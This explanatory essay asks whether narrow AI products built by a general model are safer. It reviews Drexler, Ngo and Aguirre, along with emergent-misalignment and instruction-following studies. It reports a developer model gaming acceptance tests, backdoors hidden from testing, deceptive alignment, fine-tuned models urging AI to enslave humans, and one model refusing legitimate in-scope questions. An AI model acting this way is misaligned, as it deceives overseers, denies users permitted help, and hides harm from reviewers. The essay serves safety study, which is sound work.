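# Does restricting AI products to narrow tasks reduce risk when a general model builds them?

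## What does it mean for a general model to build a narrow product?

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, can write software, summarise contracts, solve mathematical problems and interpret images, all with one set of parameters (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how a model behaves). Narrow AI systems do a single job, such as transcribing speech, flagging suspicious card payments or marking likely tumours on an X-ray. Many people regard narrow systems as safer, because a program that can only read X-rays cannot help anyone break into a bank. Under some proposals for safe AI based on this intuition, a company would keep its general model in-house and release only single-purpose products that the model has designed, coded or trained, much as in Eric Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a set of separate services.

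The general developer is a model that can do many kinds of work and that people use to design, code or train another system. The narrow product is the system that the company releases for one bounded task, and it may be a model, a program or a physical design. A specification states what the product must and must not do. It can be a page of English, a set of tests or a formula that a computer can check. Without one, nobody can tell whether a product works as intended or does something extra.

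When a general model builds a narrow product, the model stays in the company's data centre with all its abilities, and its work reaches the public through the product. How much this arrangement reduces the danger depends on how the product is narrow and how well someone other than the model can check it.

### Task, abilities and reach

Suppose a hospital takes 300 head CT scans a day, and its radiologists read them in order of arrival. A patient with a brain bleed may wait behind forty people with headaches. So the hospital buys a system that gives each scan an urgency score from 0 to 1 and sorts the reading list by score, highest first. The specification requires the system to place nearly all scans that show a bleed in the top tenth of the list, and forbids it to alter anything else in a patient's record.

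This scan sorter could be "narrow" in three senses. Its task is narrow if the instructions or the contract cover one job. Its abilities are narrow if it could do little else, even if someone tried to make it do more. Its reach is narrow if there is little it can read or change, whether data, devices, money or other systems.

A product can easily be narrow in one of these respects and broad in another. The hospital could take a general model, instruct it to score head scans and refuse everything else, and run it on a machine with no network connection whose only output is a number. Its task and reach would be narrow, but its abilities would still be broad. Or a supplier could build a tiny model that can only score scans, give it permission to edit patient records, and install it in two hundred hospitals that all take their updates from one server. That model would have almost no abilities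 but wide reach, because one bad update would scramble the queue in all two hundred hospitals on the same morning.

Task, reach and abilities also require different evidence. Anyone can establish the task by reading the instructions. An engineer can establish most of the reach by listing connections and permissions. These lie outside the product, so the engineer can cut them off without understanding how the product works. The list leaves out the effects a product has through people who act on its output. A score of 0.02 changes nothing in any database, but a radiologist who trusts it will leave that patient until the evening. Abilities are much harder to establish, because while a successful test proves that a system has an ability, a failed one may only mean that the testers tried the wrong approach.

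### Four ways to build the scan sorter

The general developer could deliver the hospital's scan sorter in at least four forms, and a reviewer checking the product can see very different things in each.

The quickest way to build a narrow product from a general model is to instruct the model to do only one task. A reviewer can read the instruction, the filters around the model and the log of every input and output. Only the instruction and filters make the product narrow. The model can still write software or draft letters, and a reviewer can't tell from reading its billions of parameters which inputs would lead it away from the task.

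A small specialised model is a neural network that has only ever processed scans. The general model might choose its structure, write the training code and select the examples. It might also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The general model would score a hundred thousand scans, and the small network would learn to reproduce those scores, including any errors. A reviewer can inspect the training data, the training code and every parameter, and can test the network on scans for which doctors already know the answer. But no parameter corresponds to a rule such as "bright patch, therefore urgent", and testing can cover only a tiny fraction of possible scans. One slice of a CT scan is typically a grid of 512 by 512 points with about 4,096 possible brightness levels each, so the number of possible slices has more than 900,000 digits. Almost all of these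 are noise that no scanner would produce, but there are still far too many realistic ones to test.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, makes the distinction between these two forms less clear. A general model that a company has fine-tuned on scans may look specialised from the outside but still have many of its earlier abilities.

The general developer could instead write an ordinary program with explicit rules: find the skull, measure the brightness inside it, look for patches in the range typical of fresh blood, and compute a score from their size and position. A reviewer can read each line and ask what it is for. Some properties, such as "this program never writes to the patient record", can be formally verified, meaning that a machine checks a proof that the program meets a written specification. But a medical program with its libraries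 can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, which makes reading all of it impractical. The reviewer also has to trust the compiler, the tool that turns readable source code into machine instructions. Hand-written rules would probably sort scans less accurately than a trained network, so the hospital may not want the version that is easiest to read.

The last form is the chip that runs any of the others. If the general developer designs it, the reviewer receives design files, which engineers can read and simulate much like a program. The finished chip is harder to check. It has billions of transistors, and comparing them with the design generally means taking sample chips apart under a microscope, which destroys the samples and leaves the other chips unexamined. The chip's specification covers operations such as multiplying numbers correctly and doesn't mention scans, but a flaw in those operations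 can make a score wrong even when the software is perfect.

A real product would combine several of these, with a specialised network inside an ordinary program that runs on a chip. Good evidence about the program does not apply to the network it calls, so the reviewer has to check each layer separately.

### Mistakes, tampering and the developer's own aims

Suppose the sorter puts a patient with an obvious bleed at the bottom of the list. This could have happened in three quite different ways.

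The general developer may have made a mistake. Perhaps most of the training scans with bleeds came from a portable scanner in the emergency department, and the network learned to recognise that scanner's image border instead of blood. It would do well on tests until the hospital replaced the scanner. The network would then have a hidden function, meaning behaviour that the specification does not call for and users do not know about, even though nobody intended it. The specification can also be wrong. If its author forgot about children, a product can meet it fully and still mishandle children's scans.

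Tampering by a third party is a familiar worry in computer security. An outsider could alter the training data, a software library, the tools around the general developer or the finished file on its way to the hospital. Such tools are already a target. A photo caption in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Cursor, a maker of coding software, warned of a maliciously modified version of the extension for Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic.

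Deliberate tampering typically produces a backdoor, a hidden function that acts only in response to a trigger. The trigger is an input or circumstance, such as a date or a particular mark in the corner of an image. If the trigger is a mark, f(x) is the score that a sorter without a backdoor gives to scan x, and g is the sorter that the hospital receives, then g(x) = f(x) for every scan without the mark and g(x) = 0 for every scan with it. In an acceptance test on ten thousand scans without the mark, g will be exactly as accurate as f.

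Finally, the harm may come from an aim of the general developer's own, a possibility peculiar to this arrangement. An "aim" here is a steady tendency from training to bring about some outcome that neither the model's owner nor the customer asked for. The word implies nothing about feelings or awareness. In a mundane case, a general developer whose training rewarded it whenever a product passed its acceptance test might build a sorter that recognises the test scans and does well only on those. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) notes researchers' warnings that more autonomous AI agents may develop behaviour that departs from their creators' intentions and becomes harder to monitor.

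The product alone will often not reveal which of these happened, because any of them could produce the same flawed line of code. The cause makes no difference to the patient, but it matters a good deal to the reviewer because it determines what else is likely to be wrong. Ordinary testing tends to catch a mistake roughly in proportion to how often it does damage. A backdoor is placed where its author expected nobody to test. If the general model has an aim of its own, that aim could affect every product it builds and every review it does of its own work.

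### How much general models already build

People at the leading AI companies no longer write most of the code themselves. Anthropic, whose general model is Claude, stated in the prospectus for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) points out that the company did not define "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and did not disclose how much of the code goes into use without human revision. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of newly merged code rose from the low single digits, before Claude Code appeared in February 2025, to over 80% in May 2026.

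Building an AI system also means choosing experiments, preparing training data and interpreting results. Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed tracking how much of that work AI performs. The company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August and collaborated on more than 90%, while no measured part was fully autonomous, Reuters reported. In February, Claude had led under 1%. The levels come from a scale by the nonprofit Epoch AI, on which leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude investigated how staff had carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

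People at Anthropic "no longer need to supply the method", so they mostly choose the goal and check the result. The company says human review will be the next bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. An automated Claude reviewer already reads every proposed change, and in a retrospective analysis the company found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. Automated systems also monitor Claude's agents. They flag around 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those go to a human, IT之家 reported. A specialised product built this way might therefore reach its first customer after very little human reading, so more depends on what an outside reviewer can find in it.

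Google is on a similar path, with somewhat more human involvement. AI generated 75% of its new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, and engineers approved the results, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Yet Decrypt reported in October that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, still needed a human to steer or contribute. The two figures are compatible because an engineer may steer a change in which AI wrote every line. The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

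The amount of code produced is a poor measure of how much the AI contribution matters. Anthropic itself called an eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". An eleven-week examination of the company by the evaluation group METR gives a better indication. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Estimates of the pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis of the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic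 in October 2026* (2026).

Nearly all of these figures describe general models helping to build the next general model, which is harder than building a scan sorter. There is less evidence about narrower work, but it is consistent with them. EconoTimes cites a survey about ordinary programs by the software company Sonar, which asked 1,149 professionals who write code or manage developers. They estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Anthropic tests each new release of Claude on work with small models. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

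## Why might narrow products be safer?

The most thorough case for narrow products is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which predates the models that now write so much of the industry's code. At the time, people who worried about advanced AI mostly pictured an agent, a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. This agent would be able to do almost anything and would rewrite itself to become more capable. Drexler thought this picture was based too closely on human minds. He expected a growing collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do whatever an all-purpose agent could do without including such an agent.

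### Drexler's services model

The argument starts by separating a product from its development. A system that translates web pages does not need information about how translation systems are made. A company can therefore put large amounts of data, computing power and time into development and release a product that only does its task. The product does not change after release, so the company can test it for as long as it likes beforehand. In the hospital's case, the general developer might work on the scan sorter for weeks, but the network the hospital receives contains none of the developer's machinery and stays the same after it passes its tests.

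Drexler imagined that specialised tools would share the development work, rather than a single general model doing it all. One tool might search for good network structures, for instance, while another improved the training method. His reasons for trusting the product mostly still apply when a general model builds it, but his reasons for being relaxed about the developer don't.

Efficiency is another reason narrow products might be safer. Drexler argued that the harder someone optimises an AI system for a bounded task, the less dangerous it gets, because optimisation strips out whatever the task does not use. Many people had assumed the opposite. A race car, for example, is built for speed and can't carry a busload of passengers. If builders rate each candidate product by S = Q − λC, where Q is how well it does the task, C is what it costs to run, and λ is the weight they put on cost, then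 an ability that adds c to the cost and nothing to Q lowers the rating by λc. An otherwise identical candidate without that ability therefore rates higher. Builders can also set λ higher than the real electricity bill would justify, to remove spare capacity.

Drexler applied the same reasoning to the systems that build the products. If people select these systems for producing components that work well, time spent on anything else counts against them, so he argued that they would have no time to spare for thinking about world domination.

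One difficulty is that some narrow tasks require very broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation, which improves the more the translator understands about history, chemistry or what people find funny. The task is still bounded, because the system receives text, produces a translation and stops. He pointed to a Google system that translated between 12 language pairs nearly as well as Google's single-pair models, with the same number of parameters as one of them (278 million). The developers did not have to define translation formally, because the training examples, scoring and resource limits defined the task implicitly. This is convenient for developers, but it leaves reviewers without a written specification to compare the system's behaviour with.

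The translation example is also slightly at odds with the argument from efficiency. Drexler says abilities far from a system's task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, will be "reliably absent". But if a translation system contains enough knowledge of chemistry to translate a textbook, somebody could put that knowledge to another use. Its safety depends on its narrow task and reach, since its abilities are no longer very narrow. The scan sorter is closer to the vision system, at least if it is a small network that has only processed scans.

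### What narrowness would limit

If someone steals the sorter and its abilities really are narrow, the thief can use it only to score head scans. An unscrupulous insurer might run it on applicants' scans to find reasons to refuse them, which would be a real but contained harm. If the sorter is a general model with an instruction to score scans, the thief can delete the instruction and use the model to write malicious software or fraudulent letters.

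Narrow abilities also limit planning. To carry out a plan, a system has to represent its situation, compare possible actions and keep track of what it has done so far. The sorter takes in one scan, outputs one number and retains nothing for the next scan. It has no information about the radiologists or the hospital's computers. Drexler relies heavily on such gaps, arguing that information missing from a system's inputs, both in training and in use, will be missing from its outputs. For example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. A backdoor could still make the sorter give a wrong score without any planning by the sorter, because any planning would have happened during development.

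Finally, a product that does not learn after release cannot adapt. If the sorter has a flaw, the flaw will not change while inspectors look for it, and a sorter that fails one inspection cannot learn from it how to pass the next. However, the sorter also can't adjust when the hospital buys a new scanner, so the supplier has to release updates.

Drexler expects developers to pool the experience of all the copies in use. If N hospitals run the sorter and the developer fixes each new kind of error as soon as it first appears, any given hospital has a 1/N chance of being the one affected, or 0.5% for two hundred hospitals. This assumes that somebody notices the error and that it does not strike every hospital at once. Each update also creates a new product that needs testing again. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler anticipates that updates to specialised models could come every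 few days, and that development cycles could shrink to hours where performance measures are good and risks are low. That pace would leave little time for the long testing that made a stable product attractive.

### What efficiency leaves in place

There is good reason to expect that an efficient scan sorter can't plan a fraud, because the abilities needed for that require a much larger model. A sorter that included a general planner would be noticeably large and slow. *Orchestrating Intelligence* estimates that in mid-2025 the strongest general models had hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters, while the strongest models for vision and speech recognition had around two billion at most, and those for controlling robots had around a hundred million.

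A hidden function can require much less computation. An example is the backdoor that gives a score of zero to any scan with a certain mark. If the sorter is an ordinary program that performs ten billion operations per scan, and checking for the mark adds 64, the computation per scan rises by less than one part in a hundred million, which nobody could distinguish from the normal variation between runs.

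A backdoor need not add any computation to a neural network. A standard network of fixed size performs the same number of multiplications on every scan, whatever its parameter values, so C is the same with or without the backdoor. Q is also the same, as long as no test scan carries the mark. The two versions therefore get the same rating at any value of λ, and optimisation does not favour the clean one. Shrinking the network would help only if the backdoor used capacity that the task needed, and a rule this simple may use very little.

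Whether a test includes the trigger depends heavily on how often the trigger appears. If it appears in one scan in a thousand, a test on 10,000 randomly chosen scans will almost certainly include it, since the chance of missing it is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. If it appears in one scan in a million, the same test has a 99% chance of missing it.

Drexler allows that a system might perform unknown tasks, and rules out only those that both use substantial resources and are irrelevant to its objectives. He wants builders to penalize a product for its off-task effects as well as its resource use, but they can only penalize effects they observe. If the general model that develops the products also chooses the tests, the candidates and the weight given to these penalties, it controls which product is selected. Drexler's remedy is to compare the work of several independent systems, which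 relies on checking much more than on efficiency.

### From services to agents

Drexler thought AI services carried risks of their own, and he titled one chapter of his report "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Good development services would make it easier to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant the all-purpose, self-improving agent of the older picture. He thought people would probably build it unless somebody actively prevented them. The same services would also help people who already meant harm.

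Other products would do damage while pleasing their users. He mentioned AI that makes games more addictive, and the chatbot XiaoIce, which was trained partly to make conversations last as long as possible. Such a product can be narrow and meet its specification exactly, yet still be bad for its users.

His most important concession is that services that exchange requests and results might together start to behave like an agent that nobody had designed. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and called for more research into the conditions under which risky behaviour emerges.

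The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, expected commercial pressure to push companies across that blurred line. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he objected that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Many tasks do not divide neatly. Ngo gave the example of the post he was writing, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind throughout. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding while another did the writing. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build them once, in a system that can pick up new tasks without retraining, but that system would no longer be a service in Drexler's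 sense.

Ngo thought the world of services would consolidate even if it came first. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep them. The separate systems then merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with a goal as open-ended as maximising shareholder value. By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

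Something also has to decide which services to call on and in what order, a role Ngo called the overseer. To get arbitrary jobs done, an overseer needs to understand the world broadly and follow plans over long periods. If it is pursuing a goal, it can use every bounded service under it to reach that goal.

A hospital could gradually build a broad system out of narrow products. It might start with a program that sorts scans, then add others that assign beds, schedule operations and draft letters to patients. To coordinate them, it might buy an overseer program and instruct it to reduce waiting times. The overseer might find that waiting times fall when the letters discourage patients from coming. The scan sorter would still be narrow, but the hospital would now be running a system that has a broad task and affects much of its work.

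Ngo agreed with much of Drexler's argument. He thought services would likely replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, and that a superintelligence made of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe. But he objected that Drexler's model described the early steps better than the later period that worried him most.

### After foundation models

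Neither of them foresaw that companies would, as they now do, train a foundation model, a large network that learns from very broad data, and adapt it to one job after another. In 2019 it was natural to suppose that each new service would need its own network, trained from scratch. Adapting a foundation model is cheaper if there are enough tasks. If training a system from scratch costs t, n systems cost nt. If a foundation model costs G and each adaptation costs a, n systems cost G + na. With invented figures of $20 million for t, $1 billion for G and $100,000 for a, the foundation model is cheaper from the 51st task onwards.

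The case for narrow products is weaker when developers build them from a general model. They keep some of the model's general abilities, and products built from the same model may all share its flaws. However, only a few companies can afford to train the most capable foundation models, so regulators have fewer companies to watch.

Slimming a model down for a single job still makes it more efficient, but this is only worthwhile where there is enough work to cover the expense. If a general model costs ten cents per scan, a hospital that runs 300 scans a day would pay about $11,000 a year, far too little to justify building and certifying a specialised network. Two hundred such hospitals would together pay about $2.2 million a year, which might be enough. A great many jobs in the economy are probably closer to the single hospital, with too little work to justify a specialised model.

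One commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post about these changes, went further and rejected the idea of a world with millions of separate AIs. The commenter thought that development was already heading towards one huge system that acts as a unit, and that GPT-4 was more unified than Drexler's readers would have expected. Current practice gives some support to both views. At Anthropic, Claude models write code, review code and have graded records of how much work AI did. These roles are separate, much as Drexler imagined, but general models from a single family fill all of them.

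Drexler has acknowledged that he "had no idea" how strong and general language models would become, but he maintains in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that "the broader picture remains intact", with general models as coordinators that pass work to specialists. His main reason is again economic. The compute needed for training grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text grows in proportion to the parameters, so training compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size. The compute that trains one model of 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. Together the smaller models would have 10 to 100 times as many parameters, and each would be 10 to 100 times cheaper to run.

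The calculation leaves out the cost of expertise and coordination, which Drexler blames for the slow spread of specialised models so far. He expects AI to take over much of that work by guiding doctors or materials scientists as they build models for their own fields. His early example of coordination is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

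If Drexler is right, narrow products will become cheap and plentiful because general models help to make them. But he also warns that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous AI resources while having hardly any abilities of its own. It would pass any test for narrow abilities despite its vast reach. Ngo had assumed that an overseer would need a broad understanding of the world, whereas Drexler's coordinator might mostly need information about where to send requests.

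Drexler has also restated why he doesn't expect capable systems to develop dangerous drives by default. In *The Resource Frame*, he argues that people expect intelligence to come with a will to survive because evolution produced every intelligence they had known. By contrast, developers select AI for performance on tasks, and the training objective doesn't include the model's own survival. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of this later work, accepts that a system with persistent, unbounded goals would tend to gather resources and protect itself, but treats such goals as a design choice.

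However, the remaining risks he lists include misuse, systems that exploit flaws in their scoring, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under evaluation while having other aims. He calls these engineering and governance problems. For a narrow product, deceptive alignment in the model that builds it is about the worst of these, because that model could add a hidden function that uses so few resources that making the product efficient would not remove it.

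### Aguirre's tool AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre reaches a similar preference with a different argument in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and capability. He worries least about systems that are high on just one of these, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) or the Go-playing program AlphaGo (highly capable). Systems that are high on two are more useful but riskier, and need careful management. He wants nobody to build systems that are high on all three. He calls everything short of that "tool AI", but doesn't assume it is safe. A chainsaw is also a tool, and it can be dangerous, though it isn't inherently unsafe as a pet tiger is.

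Under Aguirre's scheme, narrowness is only one way for a system to count as a tool. The scan sorter is highly capable at its task but neither general nor autonomous, which puts it in the same category as AlphaGo. A general model that builds such products and works for days without supervision is high in capability, generality and autonomy, so the scheme would allow the scan sorter but not the model that builds it.

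Besides a narrow description, he says that people should make the important decisions themselves, and that there should be a guarantee limiting what a system can do wherever it acts on its own. He defines a guarantee as a numerical probability of failure with a reason to believe it, as in other safety-critical industries.

This is a demanding standard for the sorter. Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that the sorter badly misjudges no more than one scan in 100,000. It would need about 300,000 test scans with no bad misjudgements, because 0.99999 to the power of 300,000 is about 0.05. At 300 scans a day, collecting them would take 1,000 days. Even then, the guarantee would hold only for scans like those in the test, so it would not cover a trigger that the test lacked. Aguirre puts his hope in mathematical proof, which already works for simple properties of short programs and which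 AI may extend to much larger programs.

He thinks humanity would give up "surprisingly little" by stopping at tools, since many of the systems that already outperform people, such as those for speech recognition or scientific prediction, are fairly narrow. Some cures would take longer, which he considers a real loss. Tools would still help people design weapons, impersonate others and manipulate customers. His answer to whether society can manage them is "a clear...maybe".

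Aguirre and Drexler disagree most sharply about whether anyone can keep AI development limited to tools. Aguirre's plan depends on limiting the computing power that goes into the largest models. Drexler expects such limits to become less effective as training gets cheaper and coordinated groups of small models take over work that once required a large one. In a world full of narrow products, risky capabilities could then be spread across many small developers, where regulators would find them harder to detect.

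## How narrow are the systems that can be built today?

Most specialised AI products today are general models with a restriction added. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that the strongest system in any one field is usually a general one. Developers who want a model for a single domain typically fine-tune a foundation model instead of training a new one. There are exceptions, such as the networks that steer self-driving cars, which don't need to learn from a huge library of text.

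When a product is made by restricting a general model, a reviewer has to find out whether the model's other abilities, such as writing software, are gone or just unused. In practice, this depends on how much work it takes to restore them. If someone can restore an ability by deleting a sentence from the product's instructions, the product's abilities were never narrow. If restoring it takes as much data and computing power as training a new network, the ability is gone for most purposes. Developers can restrict a model in several ways, and most of the results fall between these extremes.

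### Instructions and filters

The easiest restriction to apply is a written instruction to do one job and refuse everything else. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They set up each model as 21 single-purpose assistants, with instructions that listed what each assistant should handle and what it must refuse. They asked the assistants exam questions from unrelated subjects. The questions were harmless, so the only reason to refuse was that they were off-topic. The researchers asked some questions plainly and reworded others to look like requests the assistant was meant to handle.

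Qwen-3 235B, one of the best models in the test, refused 99% of the plain questions in English but only 29% of the disguised ones. On average, Qwen-3 235B, Llama-3.3 70B and Gemma-3 27B failed to refuse 12% of the plain questions and 83% of the disguised ones. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 70.72%, but its results table shows that this is the percentage-point increase from the first figure to the second.) Mistral 24B refused far more of the disguised questions (76%), but it also refused 27% of the questions it was supposed to answer. Prompts that pointed a model back to its instructions improved refusals, by up to 41% for the Llama model.

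These models are from 2025, and newer ones may follow instructions more reliably. But following instructions better would not make the model itself narrower, and neither would adding a filter, a separate program that checks requests and answers.

The software around the model can discard everything except a number when a number is the only legitimate output, as with the scan sorter. This doesn't work for a product that converses with patients.

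### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but usually too little to overwrite what the new task doesn't use. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, developers freeze the original parameters and train a small add-on. If a layer of the model is a grid W of 5,120 by 5,120 numbers, the adapted layer is W + BA, where B has 5,120 rows and 32 columns and A has 32 rows and 5,120 columns. The original grid has about 26 million parameters and the add-on has about 328,000, or 1.25% as many. Anyone who has the original model and the add-on as separate files can use the original without the add-on.

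A general model's safety training is easier to weaken than its abilities. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can badly weaken safety training. A supplier that adapts a general model to write hospital letters could therefore end up with one that keeps its old abilities but refuses fewer dangerous requests.

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the version published in *Nature*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as it had been trained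 to do. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans, and others recommended violence. Betley's team called this effect emergent misalignment.

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 for alignment.

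Betley's team used two main controls. In the first, a model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. In the second, the answers contained the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a security course. The misalignment largely disappeared, which suggested that it depended on the apparent intent behind the code.

Two later papers cast doubt on the second control. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the security-course examples did give misaligned answers when the test questions resembled the training prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on both datasets. The security-course version was no better, with 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers, compared with 1.8% to 5.2%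 for the ordinary insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed bad data with good, as would probably happen in a real product. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip. In another experiment, 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual questions, but to 25% of them when instructed to format its answers like code. Further training on as many as 10,000 harmless conversations did not fully remove this behaviour.

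A feature of the training data worked as a trigger in these models, although nobody had planted a backdoor. Such a trigger would be easy to miss in a narrow product. A reviewer would probably test the product's accuracy with questions from its own field and its general conduct with ordinary conversation, but the bad behaviour would appear mostly when ordinary conversation included material from that field.

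### How common emergent misalignment is, and what causes it

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open-weight models, training each one on secure and on insecure code with two different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became consistently more misaligned from the insecure code. The misalignment came late in DeepSeek-V3.1. In one run, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40, before its answers on other subjects got measurably worse. Stopping early would have avoided the misalignment in five of the seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

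Other training data has a stronger effect than code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, using new sets of narrowly harmful examples. The widest comparison so far is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ after it, they scored the shift as

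Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A model that deceived in half of its answers before fine-tuning and three quarters afterwards would score 0.5. Average scores across all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Comparison models fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed.

Both ends of that range call for caution. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general capability, so part of its score may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design in which LoRA modifies only some of the parts it normally would, which might explain why so little changed. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with model size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they couldn't test whether the effect becomes more common above 200 billion. They also trained each combination only once. After training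 on insecure code, their models on average gave no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, even though discrimination had increased (Δ = 0.18), so a developer who relied on that original test would have missed the change.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of people, and bad examples strengthen its representation of a malicious or reckless one. Nadaf has the most direct evidence for this, though it all comes from one model. Before any fine-tuning, he had the model process identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The pattern of differences was similar across four unrelated subjects. When he blocked that pattern during fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking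 a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so this is not yet a way to make a safe specialised product.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that talking about an evil persona is misleading because the misalignment is so uneven. Li and colleagues compared the original model's internal representation of each test question with its representation of the training prompts. The closer the two were, the more evil the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the original model's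 activity could predict which questions would get bad answers after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also changed the format of the data, rewriting advice as code or code as advice with the same content, and the misalignment rate fell by about half on average.

Superficial features of the data can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first seemed able to repair a misaligned model with only 40 good examples. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid repair disappeared once the researchers made the lengths similar.

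The two explanations may conflict less than they seem to. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a persona that appears only in certain contexts, which would also make misalignment worse near the training data. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open, because the two accounts rest on different models, data and training methods. For a company selling narrow products, the finding about distance from the training data is the most worrying, because customers will mostly ask about the product's own subject. If a general model writes the fine-tuning examples, their quality may affect much more than the task they are meant to teach.

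### Training small, distilling and pruning

All these problems come from starting with a general model. An alternative is to train a small network only on the narrow task. This works well in some fields, but it fails on a task that Michaud and colleagues constructed.

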